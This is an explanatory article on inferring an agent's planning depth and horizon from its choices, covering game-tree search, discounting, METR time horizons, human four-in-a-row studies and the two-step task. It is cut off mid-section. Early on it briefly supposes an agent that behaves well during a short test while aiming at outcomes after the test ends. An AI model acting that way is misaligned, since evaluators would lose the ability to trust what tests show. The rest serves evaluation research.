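# Estimating an AI agent's planning horizon and search depth from its behavior

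## What does it mean to say that an agent plans a number of steps ahead?

An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, an animal or a machine. It plans when it chooses an action by working out what may follow from it. A chess player plans when she considers her opponent's reply before moving, and routing software plans when it compares whole routes before choosing one. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists usually describe planning as a search through possible futures. Agents differ in how far ahead they search.

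Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) describe planning as "an internal and inherently unobservable process" in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*. Researchers therefore mostly study it by fitting a computational model of a planner to people's choices and checking how well the model predicts them. The same approach could in principle work on an AI system whose internals are hidden from the tester.

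How far ahead an agent plans affects how much an evaluator can learn from a short test. A test lasting a few steps exposes most of what drives an agent's choices if they respond only to the next few steps. But good conduct in that test is weaker evidence if the agent responds to outcomes hundreds of steps away, because it may be giving up a small benefit now for something it gets after the test ends.

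### A tree with two moves and two replies

Suppose two players take turns. The first can play A or B, and the second has two possible replies to each. One move by one player is a *ply*, so this game tree is two plies deep and ends in four positions. The general term for a branching set of future states is a *decision tree*.

| First player's move | Estimate right after the move | Estimate after reply 1 | Estimate after reply 2 | Value passed back up |
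|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The estimates come from a *heuristic function*, a quick way to score a position without looking any further ahead. A high score means the position favors the first player. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) mentions a common heuristic function in chess, which counts each side's pieces and gives different points to pawns, knights and rooks.

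A player who applies the heuristic function one ply ahead compares 5 with 2 and plays A. Researchers call this the *myopic model*. A player who looks one ply further must account for an opponent who wants low numbers. After A the opponent will choose reply 1, so A is worth 1. After B the opponent will choose reply 2, so B is worth 3, and the player who looks two plies ahead plays B. *Minimax backup* is the procedure of taking the minimum at the opponent's turns and the maximum at one's own, and passing the result up the tree. Claude Shannon based a 1950 design for a chess-playing machine on it. The *principal variation* is the line of play currently estimated to be best for both sides, here B followed by reply 2. It can change as the search continues and the estimates improve.

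Real trees are too big to search completely, because K options at each of N decisions give K to the power N sequences. In four-in-a-row, a board game used in laboratory studies, players put pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board and try to line up four. The first two moves, one by each player, allow 36 × 35 = 1,260 sequences, and the first four allow more than 1.4 million. An agent therefore has to stop simulating at some point and rely on its heuristic function. The number of steps it simulates before doing so is its *search depth*.

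### Four quantities that go by the name of depth or horizon

That definition is not enough on its own, because most searches go deeper along some lines than others. A sensible player follows a dangerous-looking line for a long way and drops a silly one at once. Some published studies therefore report the length of the principal variation, and others report the deepest branch searched. Van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the principal variation. Their model fitted people's moves in four-in-a-row best with a depth of 4 to 6, while some branches of its trees ran to seven moves. They caution that the later moves in a plan of depth 5 are less definite than the earlier ones, because random error in the model's estimates adds up along a branch. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied language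 models playing the same game and counted the deepest branch instead. Both studies count plies, but their depths are not directly comparable.

The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much later outcomes matter to the agent. It is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward k steps away is weighted by γ to the power k. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) often call this sum the effective planning horizon, as *POMRL* (2022) does. It comes to 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The sum is only a rough scale, because rewards beyond it still count. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 percent of the total weight, and later steps carry the rest. In the broad sense, "planning horizon" means how far into the future outcomes can still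 affect the choice, whether the agent uses a hard cutoff or discounting.

Discounting alone can make a capable planner look short-sighted. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two simulated agents that may gather observations before committing to a choice. One values only reward, and the other also values information. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically when choosing between uncertain payoffs, each making about two observations. At γ = 0.99, the success rate of the agent that valued information was 22 percentage points higher than the other's.

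An agent may have a low discount factor γ because its model of the world is inaccurate, not because it prefers quick rewards. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses lowering γ on purpose in this case, because the agent does better if it relies less on distant predictions. The best value of γ rises as the model becomes more accurate.

The symbol γ means different things in different papers. In Chen and colleagues' "discount model", a position's value is a weighted average of the result of the search beneath it, with weight γ, and the immediate estimate, with weight 1 − γ. In the tree above, this makes A worth 5 − 4γ and B worth 2 + γ, so the preferred move switches from A to B once γ passes 0.6. If γ is zero in this model, the agent ignores what it found deeper in the tree, which is different from not caring about the future. Van Opheusden and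 colleagues use γ for the probability that a search stops after each round.

The remaining quantity, *behavioral lookahead*, is the most distant consequence to which an agent's choices demonstrably respond, whatever computation produces the response. It can exceed search depth. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sums rewards over a few simulated steps and adds a learned estimate of long-term value near the end of the plan. This estimate lets the agent account for events well beyond the end of even a short plan. In one simulated environment, agents planning 5 and 9 steps ahead eventually performed equally well, although the 9-step agent reached that level sooner. Behavioral lookahead can also be shorter than search depth if an agent explores deep branches but the results don't affect its choices.

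All four numbers can differ in one agent, such as a program that plays a board game for a reward at the end. On one turn, it follows an attacking line for seven plies, finds that the attack fails and abandons it. It ends up preferring a line that is four plies long. Its designer set γ to 0.99 per ply, which gives an effective horizon of 100. Its heuristic function, trained on thousands of finished games, gives a low score to a formation that usually loses about twenty plies later, so the program avoids it. Seven, four, 100 and twenty are all defensible answers to how far ahead the program looks. The twenty holds only for the game the program was trained on. If the rules changed so that the formation became harmless, the program would still avoid it until it was retrained.

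### METR's "time horizon" is something else

The word "horizon" has another sense in AI news. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely shared chart of their "time horizons". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model can complete with 50 percent success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times human experts on each task, mostly in software. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

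The result measures the difficulty of tasks in units of human labor, not how long the AI works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Equal ratios on this scale do not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and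 more open-ended tasks. It also cites MIT Technology Review as saying that people often misread the original chart.

A long time horizon in METR's sense does not imply a long planning horizon. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. An agent could do hours of such work with little foresight, by remembering well and choosing the next fix sensibly. Conversely, a chess program may search twenty plies deep and be unable to do any of METR's tasks.

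### From choices to an estimate

People and many programs do not choose the same move every time, so a model of a planner needs some randomness. The *softmax choice rule* makes higher-valued actions more probable without making them certain. It gives action a the probability

P(a) = exp(V(a)/τ) / Σ exp(V(b)/τ),

where V is the value the planner assigns, the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With τ = 1 in the tree above, the myopic player picks A about 95 percent of the time and the two-ply player picks it about 12 percent of the time.

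The *likelihood* of a set of choices is the probability that a given model would have produced them, found by multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices. Suppose an agent meets the position three times and plays B, B and A. The likelihood is about 0.002 under the myopic model and 0.092 under the two-ply model, so these choices are 43 times as likely under the two-ply model. Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. Lower values then mean a better fit, and here they are 6.1 for the myopic model and 2.4 for the two-ply model. Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters to make this value as low as possible.

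A parameter is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Temperature often isn't, because doubling both τ and every value V leaves each probability unchanged. Chen and colleagues left temperature out of their models for this reason. Estimates of search depth have a related problem, because they depend on when the model stops searching. Van Opheusden and colleagues' main model stops at random, and often continues after its decision has settled. When they let it stop once further search was unlikely to change the decision, the depth estimates were lower, but the threshold for stopping cannot be identified from choices alone. Experts still planned deeper than novices across a range of thresholds, so the comparison between players is better supported than the absolute figure of 4 to 6.

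*Model recovery* tests whether a fitting method works with the amount of data available. The researcher simulates choices from a model with known parameters, then checks whether the fitting procedure recovers the right model and parameters. Van Opheusden and colleagues report that their procedure can reliably infer planning depth from choices and distinguish it from the weights in the heuristic function. They add that this holds for the board features in their model, and that people may use others. Recovery can reveal a bad procedure, but it cannot show that the real agent resembles any of the candidate models. The data may also be too limited to answer more detailed questions. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, concluded that brains plan in a focused, depth-limited and serial way, but that existing data could not settle finer points about the algorithm.

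### What counts as behavior

Choices are the main evidence, and for some systems the only evidence, but response times can add to them. Van Opheusden and colleagues used the size of the tree their model built on each turn to predict how long the player had thought. The average correlation with the real times was modest, at 0.35, but they had fitted the model only to choices. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that online chess players seem to spend longer on positions where extra thought improves the move more, and that this pattern is clearer in stronger players.

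For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is the computation it uses before acting, such as the number of positions it examines or the amount of text it generates. Clock time is a poor substitute because it varies greatly with the company running the model and with the agent's setup. METR does not report exactly how long AI agents take on its tasks for this reason.

A language model's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before its answer, is further evidence that needs separate treatment. The full trace may be unavailable. Of the 27 models in Chen and colleagues' tournament, only 14 supplied complete traces, and the proprietary ones returned summaries. A trace also may not show what determined the choice. In the traces Chen and colleagues could read, the language models wrote out moves several plies deep, yet the myopic model predicted their choices better than one that used the whole written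 tree. Activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs, might help settle such cases, but reading them requires access to the network.

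## How is search depth estimated from the moves of human board-game players?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether strong chess players search deeper than weak ones. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot published work in which players thought aloud while choosing a move, and he found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players. The stronger players were better at memorizing a position and rebuilding it. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test in 1973 and added scrambled positions, many of them illegal. Players rebuilt real positions better than scrambled ones, which led to the idea that people store positions as small familiar patterns, or chunks. On this view, experts recognize more patterns and need not search more. Kuperwajs and colleagues recount that some later studies again found no difference in search, while others found that time pressure or counting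 backwards, which should disrupt search more than recognition, hurt experts more than novices. One compromise holds that players go from novice to expert through better search, then from expert to grandmaster through pattern recognition. There is still no step-by-step model of human planning in chess that could settle the question.

Researchers can model simple laboratory tasks precisely, but many are only a few steps deep, so researchers can't use them to measure deeper planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues chose four-in-a-row, a game of intermediate complexity. Its rules are simple and few people have played it before, yet it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which the game is still going. A good player has reason to look well ahead, and a computer can still simulate the player's choice.

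### How the model chooses a move

The model plays four-in-a-row imperfectly, and ten adjustable parameters govern its errors. Its heuristic function scores the board on five features: how close the pieces are to the center, pairs of adjacent pieces, pairs with a gap, threes, and completed fours. A pair or a three counts only if the player could still extend it to four. Each feature has a weight, and one side's patterns raise the score while the other side's lower it.

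Another parameter, C, multiplies the pattern weights of the player about to move. That player can win at once by completing a three, while the opponent's three can still be blocked. For example, let's say the made-up weights are 4 for a three and 1 for a pair, and C = 1.5. If Black is to move and has one three against two white pairs, the patterns add 1.5 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 4 to Black's score.

The model simulates two kinds of human error before it searches. With a small probability λ, the lapse rate, it plays a random move. Otherwise, it drops each individual pattern that could appear on the board with probability δ. It ignores a dropped pattern, such as a three on one particular diagonal, for that turn's entire search. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret this dropping as a lapse of attention.

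The search is *best-first*, meaning each round extends the line that currently looks best. Suppose the heuristic function scores Black's two candidate moves at 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the 2.3 move by adding White's replies, which score 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White wants a low score, so minimax backup lowers the move's value from 2.3 to 0.3. The 1.8 move is now the better candidate, so the next round extends it.

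Whenever the model extends a position, it scores every legal move, adds random noise to each score, and *prunes* (discards) the moves that fall more than a threshold θ below the best. It prunes before it checks whether anybody has won, so if it has dropped the relevant four-in-a-row pattern, it may discard a winning move and not consider it again. People also miss immediate wins, which would be hard to explain with a model that always found them.

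After each round, the model stops with probability γ, and it always stops once it has determined the result of the game for certain. It then plays the move with the highest value. Without the second stopping rule, the number of rounds would average 1/γ, so a player with γ = 0.01 would average 100 rounds per move, with far more or fewer on some turns.

### Turning ten parameters into a depth

The ten parameters are C, θ, γ, δ, λ and the five feature weights. Search depth is not one of them, so van Opheusden and colleagues estimate it by running the model with a player's fitted parameters ten times on each of 5,482 positions from human games and averaging the length of the principal variation.

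The result describes how a simulated player with those parameters behaves on a standard set of positions, not how far the person looked ahead on any particular turn. Because the positions are standard, someone doesn't get a higher depth just for playing complicated games. In fits to human data, planning depth correlated strongly with the stopping probability (rank correlation −0.87) and only weakly with the pruning threshold (−0.21). Planning depth is therefore mostly a readable measure of how many rounds of search the model needs to imitate a player.

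The researchers derive two other measures. The *feature drop rate* is δ. *Heuristic quality* is the correlation, across the same positions, between the heuristic score and the result under perfect play. They found these results by running the search without noise or pruning for up to 200,000 rounds, and counted the few unresolved positions as draws. The three measures separately track whether a player searches more, overlooks less or judges positions better, any of which could improve play.

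### Estimating a likelihood by simulation

Researchers can't directly calculate the likelihood of a player's moves under this model, because the exact probability of a single move would require a sum over every combination of dropped patterns, every possible search length and every noise value in the tree. They can easily run the model, though, and see which moves it plays.

One can estimate the log-likelihood of a person's move by running the model a fixed number of times in the same position and counting how often it plays that move. If no run matches, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Adding one to both the number of matches and the number of runs removes the infinity but leaves a bias. Suppose the model would play the person's move once in a hundred tries, so that the true log-likelihood is −4.6. Ten runs will usually produce no match, and the adjusted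 estimate is then log(1/11), or −2.4. This bias makes the model look much better than it is on the moves it predicts worst.

*Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) points out that a single improbable move can bias the total log-likelihood by a point or more. Researchers often treat a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence for one model over another, so a few improbable moves could change which model they favor.

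Their remedy, *inverse binomial sampling*, is to keep running the model until it plays the person's move. If the match comes on draw K, the estimated log-likelihood is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or zero if the first draw matches. A match on draw 4 gives −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = −1.83.

On average, this sum gives the correct value, log p, whatever the probability p that the model plays the person's move. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all miss, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The average estimate is therefore −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is the standard series for log p. Any one estimate may still be well off. If p is 1/4, the true value is −1.39, but a match on draw 4 gives −1.83.

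The method also uses computing time where it is needed. It takes 1/p draws on average, so a move that the model nearly always plays needs one or two and a one-in-a-hundred move needs about a hundred. The variance of a single estimate never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Over 100 moves, the standard deviation can still reach nearly 13 points, so a careful comparison of models needs repeated estimates. Averaging them reduces the random error but would not reduce a bias, which grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

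The remaining step is to search for the best parameters, using noisy likelihood estimates and without knowing which changes will raise the likelihood. Van Opheusden and colleagues used multilevel coordinate search for their 2023 results. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the fitting procedure with a different optimizer, *Bayesian adaptive direct search*, which Acerbi and Ma developed for problems where each evaluation is noisy and takes a lot of computation. It alternates between two methods. The first fits a smooth statistical surface to the likelihood estimates near the best point so far and uses the surface to choose which parameters to try next. When this stops finding improvements, the second tries points on a grid around the current best, widening the grid after a success and narrowing it after a failure. The smooth surface pools neighboring estimates, so their random errors partly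 cancel. The highest estimate still tends to be too high because of random error, so van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma recommend estimating the likelihood again after the search.

Flexible models can also fit chance patterns in the data. To guard against this, the researchers used fivefold *cross-validation*. They divided the data into five parts, fitted the parameters on four, predicted the moves in the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. An extra parameter then helps only if it improves predictions of moves that were not used to fit it.

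Fitting one model to one participant's moves took about an hour on 20 processor cores, which made a full model recovery test impractical. Van Opheusden and colleagues instead used checks that needed less computation, such as fitting the same participant twice and comparing estimates from different sessions. The depth estimates agreed well in these checks, which shows that the procedure is consistent but not that its estimates are correct.

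### How well the model predicts people

In the main experiment, 40 people played one another for about 50 minutes with no time limit and made about 137 moves each. With parameters fitted to each person, the model predicted 40.8 percent of held-out moves exactly. A random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time on an empty board and somewhat more often as the board filled up.

The researchers compared the main model with 22 alternatives. Some lacked a component, others had an extra one, and the rest replaced one part of the algorithm with another, for instance by searching every branch to the same depth. Predictions depended on a heuristic function built from features, a tree search and some mechanism for overlooking things. Several versions of the search worked, and van Opheusden and colleagues present their main model as a simple representative of a family. The case for tree search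 is easiest to see in individual positions. In one, the version without a tree prefers a losing move while the main model's move holds a draw, but seeing this requires following a forced sequence of ten moves.

Other experiments tested the model on data not used to fit it. Forty more participants played against computers, then chose between two given moves in a series of positions and rated their chances of winning in others. With parameters fitted to their games, the model predicted 58.6 percent of the two-way choices, against 50 percent for guessing, and its predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the participants' own. These figures are modest, though the researchers had picked positions that would be hard for both people and the model. In another test, 30 observers watched short clips of play and tried to tell people from the model, and they were right 55.4 percent of the time.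 This result supports the model less than it may seem to, because the clips averaged only about nine moves and accuracy rose slowly with clip length.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence about depth. Ten people played while a camera recorded where they looked, and the squares the model visited in its search had an average correlation of 0.54 with the squares they looked at. When the researchers separated the squares in the principal variation, the line of play the model rated best, by depth, squares at every depth down to seven helped predict where people looked. Those nearest the present move helped most. This is consistent with people tracing lines of play with their eyes, but it isn't conclusive, because a square seven plies down that line may attract attention for a simpler reason, such as lying next to a cluster of pieces.

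These fits give depths of 4 to 6 plies, which are higher than players informally report or earlier studies found. The random stopping rule accounts for some of the difference.

### Practice and time pressure

Van Opheusden and colleagues ran a learning experiment in which thirty people completed five sessions, each no more than two days after the last. Players' strength, measured on the Elo scale used in chess, rose by about 90 points between the first and fifth sessions, enough for them to score roughly 63 percent against their earlier selves. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply over the whole experiment. The feature drop rate fell, and heuristic quality declined slightly.

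The researchers used the model to divide up the 90-point gain, attributing 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, with a loss of about 7 from heuristic quality. These figures don't add up to 90, and the uncertainties on the two larger ones are more than 10 points each. Players did search deeper with practice, but overlooking less helped them at least as much. They also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time can't explain the deeper planning.

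To test whether the result holds outside the laboratory, the group obtained data from Peak, a company whose mobile app includes the game. They randomly selected 1,000 users who had played at least 100 games and fitted the model to each successive block of 20 games. Across the 100 games, depth rose by a little under one ply and the feature drop rate fell, as in the laboratory. Heuristic quality also improved, which it had not done in the laboratory. The app users had started with worse judgment of positions than the laboratory participants, so they had more to learn.

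Practice changes many things at once, so a study of practice can't show that the depth measure responds to the amount of thinking. The time-pressure experiment changed thinking time directly. Another 30 people played games with a randomly assigned limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth rose with the limit, by a little over half a ply from the shortest to the longest, as it should if it reflects how much computation a player does.

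Although players searched deeper with more time, their playing strength did not improve, and the best estimate was a slight decline. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that players also overlooked more features at the longest time limit, which canceled the benefit of the extra search.

| | Five laboratory sessions | First 100 games on the app | Longer time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Up | Up | No clear change |
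| Planning depth | Up | Up | Up |
| Feature drop rate | Down | Down | Up |
| Heuristic quality | Slightly down | Up | No clear change |

This explanation is strange because there is no obvious reason for people to overlook more when they have more time. Perhaps their attention wanders, or perhaps the fit attributes some of their behavior to the wrong parameter, so that a change in how they search appears partly as a change in what they miss. The depth result is also less secure than the practice results (p = 0.019, against less than 0.001), and players used only a fraction of the time they had. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to infer depth from skill, since by these estimates the same people searched deeper without playing better.

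A last experiment used the older chess studies' method of having people rebuild positions from memory. Nineteen people who had completed the learning experiment and 19 who had never played the game studied positions for ten seconds and then rebuilt them. The experienced players left out fewer pieces, put down fewer of the wrong color, and were better at restoring patterns that matter in the game. For example, they correctly rebuilt one three-in-a-row 84 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the newcomers. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper perception of such patterns lets a player evaluate more positions per second, and so search deeper in the same time. If they are right, the two sides in the chess dispute were describing parts of one process. However, the experiment doesn't directly test the link between perception and search depth, and four-in-a-row has far fewer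 patterns to learn than chess.

### People who have never played the game before

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe much shallower search in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. They designed 121 variants of tic-tac-toe with different board sizes and rules. In some, only diagonal lines win, and in others the first player to complete a line loses. For their main test of how people choose moves, 302 people played one another at 40 of these games plus tic-tac-toe itself. Each person played six different games, and together they made 9,892 moves.

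The researchers' preferred model, the Intuitive Gamer, is myopic. It scores a move higher for extending the player's own line, blocking the opponent's, and being near the center. The score for a line doubles with each additional piece. Making a line of three (when three is not enough to win) scores 2³ = 8, and preventing the opponent from making the same line scores 2²·⁵, or about 5.7. Blocking scores lower because people tend to favor attack over defense. A softmax choice rule then turns these scores into probabilities.

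Collins and colleagues compared the Intuitive Gamer with an "Expert Gamer" based on the four-in-a-row model. The Expert Gamer runs 636 rounds of search per move, the average from van Opheusden and colleagues' fits, and reaches a depth of about five plies. It evaluates more than 31,000 positions per move, while the Intuitive Gamer evaluates about 57. The Intuitive Gamer predicted the newcomers' moves better by 0.51 log-likelihood points per move, typically giving the move they played about 1.7 times the probability. In a mixture of the Intuitive Gamer, the Expert Gamer and random play, the Intuitive Gamer had the largest share in 37 of the 41 games and for 259 of the 302 players. It did worst on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on some unusual games, such as those where completing a line loses. Late in a game, when few moves remain, models that search deeper predicted moves about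 as well.

The two models in this comparison differ in more than depth, so the result doesn't establish that newcomers search one ply and experienced players five. The Expert Gamer scores the whole board, while the Intuitive Gamer scores only the effect of the latest move. The Expert Gamer also lacks the dropped features, pruning and individually fitted weights that helped the original model predict people. Collins and colleagues note that the Expert Gamer sometimes puts high probability on a few strong moves that a beginner would find counterintuitive, and that it spreads its predictions widely when deep search shows a certain loss. A deep-search model that also overlooked things might have predicted people better.

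Another of their experiments isolates depth more cleanly, though it tested judgments about games rather than moves. They asked 238 people to predict, from the rules alone, how each game was likely to end. The Intuitive Gamer, playing against itself a handful of times, accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's answers across games, compared with 65 percent for the Expert Gamer. When the researchers deepened the Intuitive Gamer's search and changed nothing else, it matched people's answers less closely.

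Experience surely explains some of the gap between the two sets of results, but probably not all of it. In the learning experiment, practice added about one ply in five sessions, while the app users were already above five plies in their first 20 games. Either people go from one ply to five within their first few games and then improve slowly, or much of the gap comes from differences between the models. Fitting one family of models, with depth as a free parameter, to people's first and twentieth games would help decide between these explanations. Until then, Collins and colleagues have good evidence that a myopic model better describes first encounters with a game, but they don't have a depth estimate comparable with the figure of 4 to 6.

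### Finding what the search model misses

The four-in-a-row model mispredicts more than half of people's moves, and it is hard to tell which errors reflect a mechanism the model lacks and which reflect people's unpredictability. Past the opening, most positions occur only once even in a very large set of games, so a researcher usually can't look up what other players did in the same position.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a way around this, which is to train a neural network to predict people's choices and look for positions where it disagrees with the cognitive model. With enough data, the network can learn almost any regularity, so its accuracy roughly indicates how predictable people are. Members of the group that built the four-in-a-row model did this with nearly 11 million games from the Peak app. They trained 25 networks of increasing size, each taking the board as input and giving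 a probability for every square, until larger networks were hardly any better.

The best network predicted 41.7 percent of the moves in a test set. The search model, with one set of parameters for the whole population, predicted 34.9 percent. The gap in log-likelihood was 0.30 per move. Neither model had information about who was playing, so a model fitted to one person could score higher than the network.

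The researchers then ranked positions by how much the two sets of predictions differed and checked the largest disagreements by hand. Three tendencies stood out. App users often opened in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. They also played next to patterns that no longer had room to become four-in-a-row, and they blocked immediate threats that the search model missed. The model's heuristic function and pruning rule each seem reasonable, but together they caused this last failure. The heuristic function scored attractive attacking moves so high that the necessary defensive move fell below the pruning threshold, and the model discarded it before searching.

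Adding a preference for corners helped very slightly. A special weight for immediate threats helped more, and giving value to the dead patterns brought no further gain. The best revised model closed about 0.03 of the 0.30 gap in prediction between the search model and the network, leaving about nine-tenths of it unexplained. The rest may partly reflect how people search, and partly how they judge positions or where they habitually play.

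The network that did best uses no tree search and converts a board into move probabilities in a single pass. It had learned from about 75 million human moves, including any that people found by thinking ahead, so its success isn't evidence that people don't search. But it does mean that a network that doesn't plan can predict a planner's choices better than a planning model can.

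## Can a task be designed so that a single choice shows how far the agent looked?

A researcher can construct a *depth-separating position*, a test state in which agents that look different distances ahead should choose differently. Chess puzzles with a forced win are an example, and researchers have also given them to the game-playing program AlphaZero. In many positions that arise in ordinary games, a shallow search and a deep one lead to the same move.

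Suppose a player must take one of two routes and collects points at each of three steps. All the points are visible from the start.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total after one step | Total after two | Total after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | −10 | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A player who looks one or two steps ahead should take A, and a player who looks three steps ahead should take B. Nobody chooses perfectly, so suppose the short-sighted player takes B 10 percent of the time and the far-sighted player takes it 90 percent of the time. A single choice of B is then nine times as likely from the far-sighted player. Four choices of B in four similar positions are more than 6,000 times as likely from the far-sighted player.

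Repetition rules out only luck. A player who has learned that tempting first steps usually end badly would also take B every time, and so would one who likes the route on the right. A researcher can test for these explanations with a control position that changes the −10 to 0 and leaves everything else alone, so that A is better at every depth. A player who switches to A was responding to the loss at step three, which establishes a behavioral lookahead of at least three steps. The switch doesn't establish how the player came to respond to the loss, or whether the player can look further.

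Choosing A is harder to interpret. The player may have looked only one or two steps ahead, or may have looked three steps ahead and overlooked the loss. The player may also have seen the loss and given it little weight. With a discount factor γ, A is worth 6 − 10γ² and B is worth 2 + γ + γ², so a player who sees all three steps still prefers A if γ is below about 0.56. Finally, the player may have looked more than three steps ahead. If a fourth step adds 12 points to A and nothing to B, the totals become 8 and 4, so a player who looks four steps ahead chooses A, as does one who looks only one step ahead.

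### Planning, or repeating what paid off

The two-step task, the best-known planning test in psychology, tests whether people use their knowledge of where actions lead, which is a more basic question than how far ahead they look. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people complete 201 trials each. On each trial, the participant first chose between two options, X and Y, which led to one of two states, labeled red and blue here. X led to red 70 percent of the time and blue 30 percent of the time, and Y did the reverse. In either state, the participant then chose between two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly so that there was always something to learn, but the 70 and 30 percent probabilities stayed fixed.

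A *model-free* learner repeats actions that led to reward, without representing where they lead. A *model-based* learner uses the transition probabilities to work out which action is worth most. The two learners choose differently after a rare transition. Suppose a participant values red and blue at 0.5 each, chooses X, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner chooses X again because it was rewarded. A model-based learner raises the value of blue, say to 0.6, which makes X worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and Y worth 0.57, so it switches to Y.

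| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

A single choice in this task is weak evidence of how a person learns, because people also tend to repeat their last choice whatever its outcome was. Daw and colleagues looked at the pattern over many trials and found signs of both kinds of learning. Reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. The estimated effect of reward was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 people, and the model-based pattern was clear in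 10. When the researchers fitted a model that mixes the two sets of values, the median weight was 61 percent on the model-free values and 39 percent on the model-based ones. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free learning, also reflected model-based predictions, especially in people whose choices were more model-based.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two later objections to reading the choices this way. One is that a sophisticated model-free learner can produce the pattern that is supposed to show planning. For example, it might treat "blue just paid" as a cue and learn by trial and error that Y tends to pay after that cue. After the rare transition in the example, this learner would switch to Y just as a planner would, without using the transition probabilities.

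The other objection is that someone who plans with a wrong model of the task can look model-free. A participant who lands on blue after choosing X may conclude that the connections have changed, so that X now leads to blue and Y to red, each 60 percent of the time. If blue is worth 0.6 and red 0.5, X is worth 0.56 and Y 0.54. Repeating X is then the planned choice, although the standard analysis counts it as model-free. So the 61 and 39 percent figures can't be read as the shares of behavior without and with planning.

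People may also have had little reason to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people no incentive to be model-based, and includes data from a later version with a larger payoff. A low model-based weight in the original version could therefore mean that people sensibly chose to save effort.

Using new problems partly answers the first objection, because a model-free learner needs practice. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants could see the whole map and never saw the same map twice, which makes model-free solutions unlikely. The paper still claims only that people seem to adapt their planning depth to the problem, and leaves open which algorithm they use to do it.

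A measure of planning is also more convincing if it predicts behavior in a separate decision. In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool built the two-step logic into a game in which people collected treasure on three islands and traveled between them by boat. Each boat went to its usual island 80 percent of the time and to another island otherwise. People left an island sooner when the other islands had more to offer, and this effect was strongest in those whose boat choices looked most model-based. If the measure reflected only an artifact of the boat choices, it would be less likely to predict how people decided when to leave.

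### Disks on a moving screen

Two steps are too few to measure depth. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015) used a longer task designed to distinguish search depths. They illustrate it with a small tree whose first choice is between 64 points and 16. A player who looks one step ahead takes the 64, can then get only 16 more, and finishes with 80. A player who looks two steps ahead takes the 16 to reach an 81, and finishes with 97.

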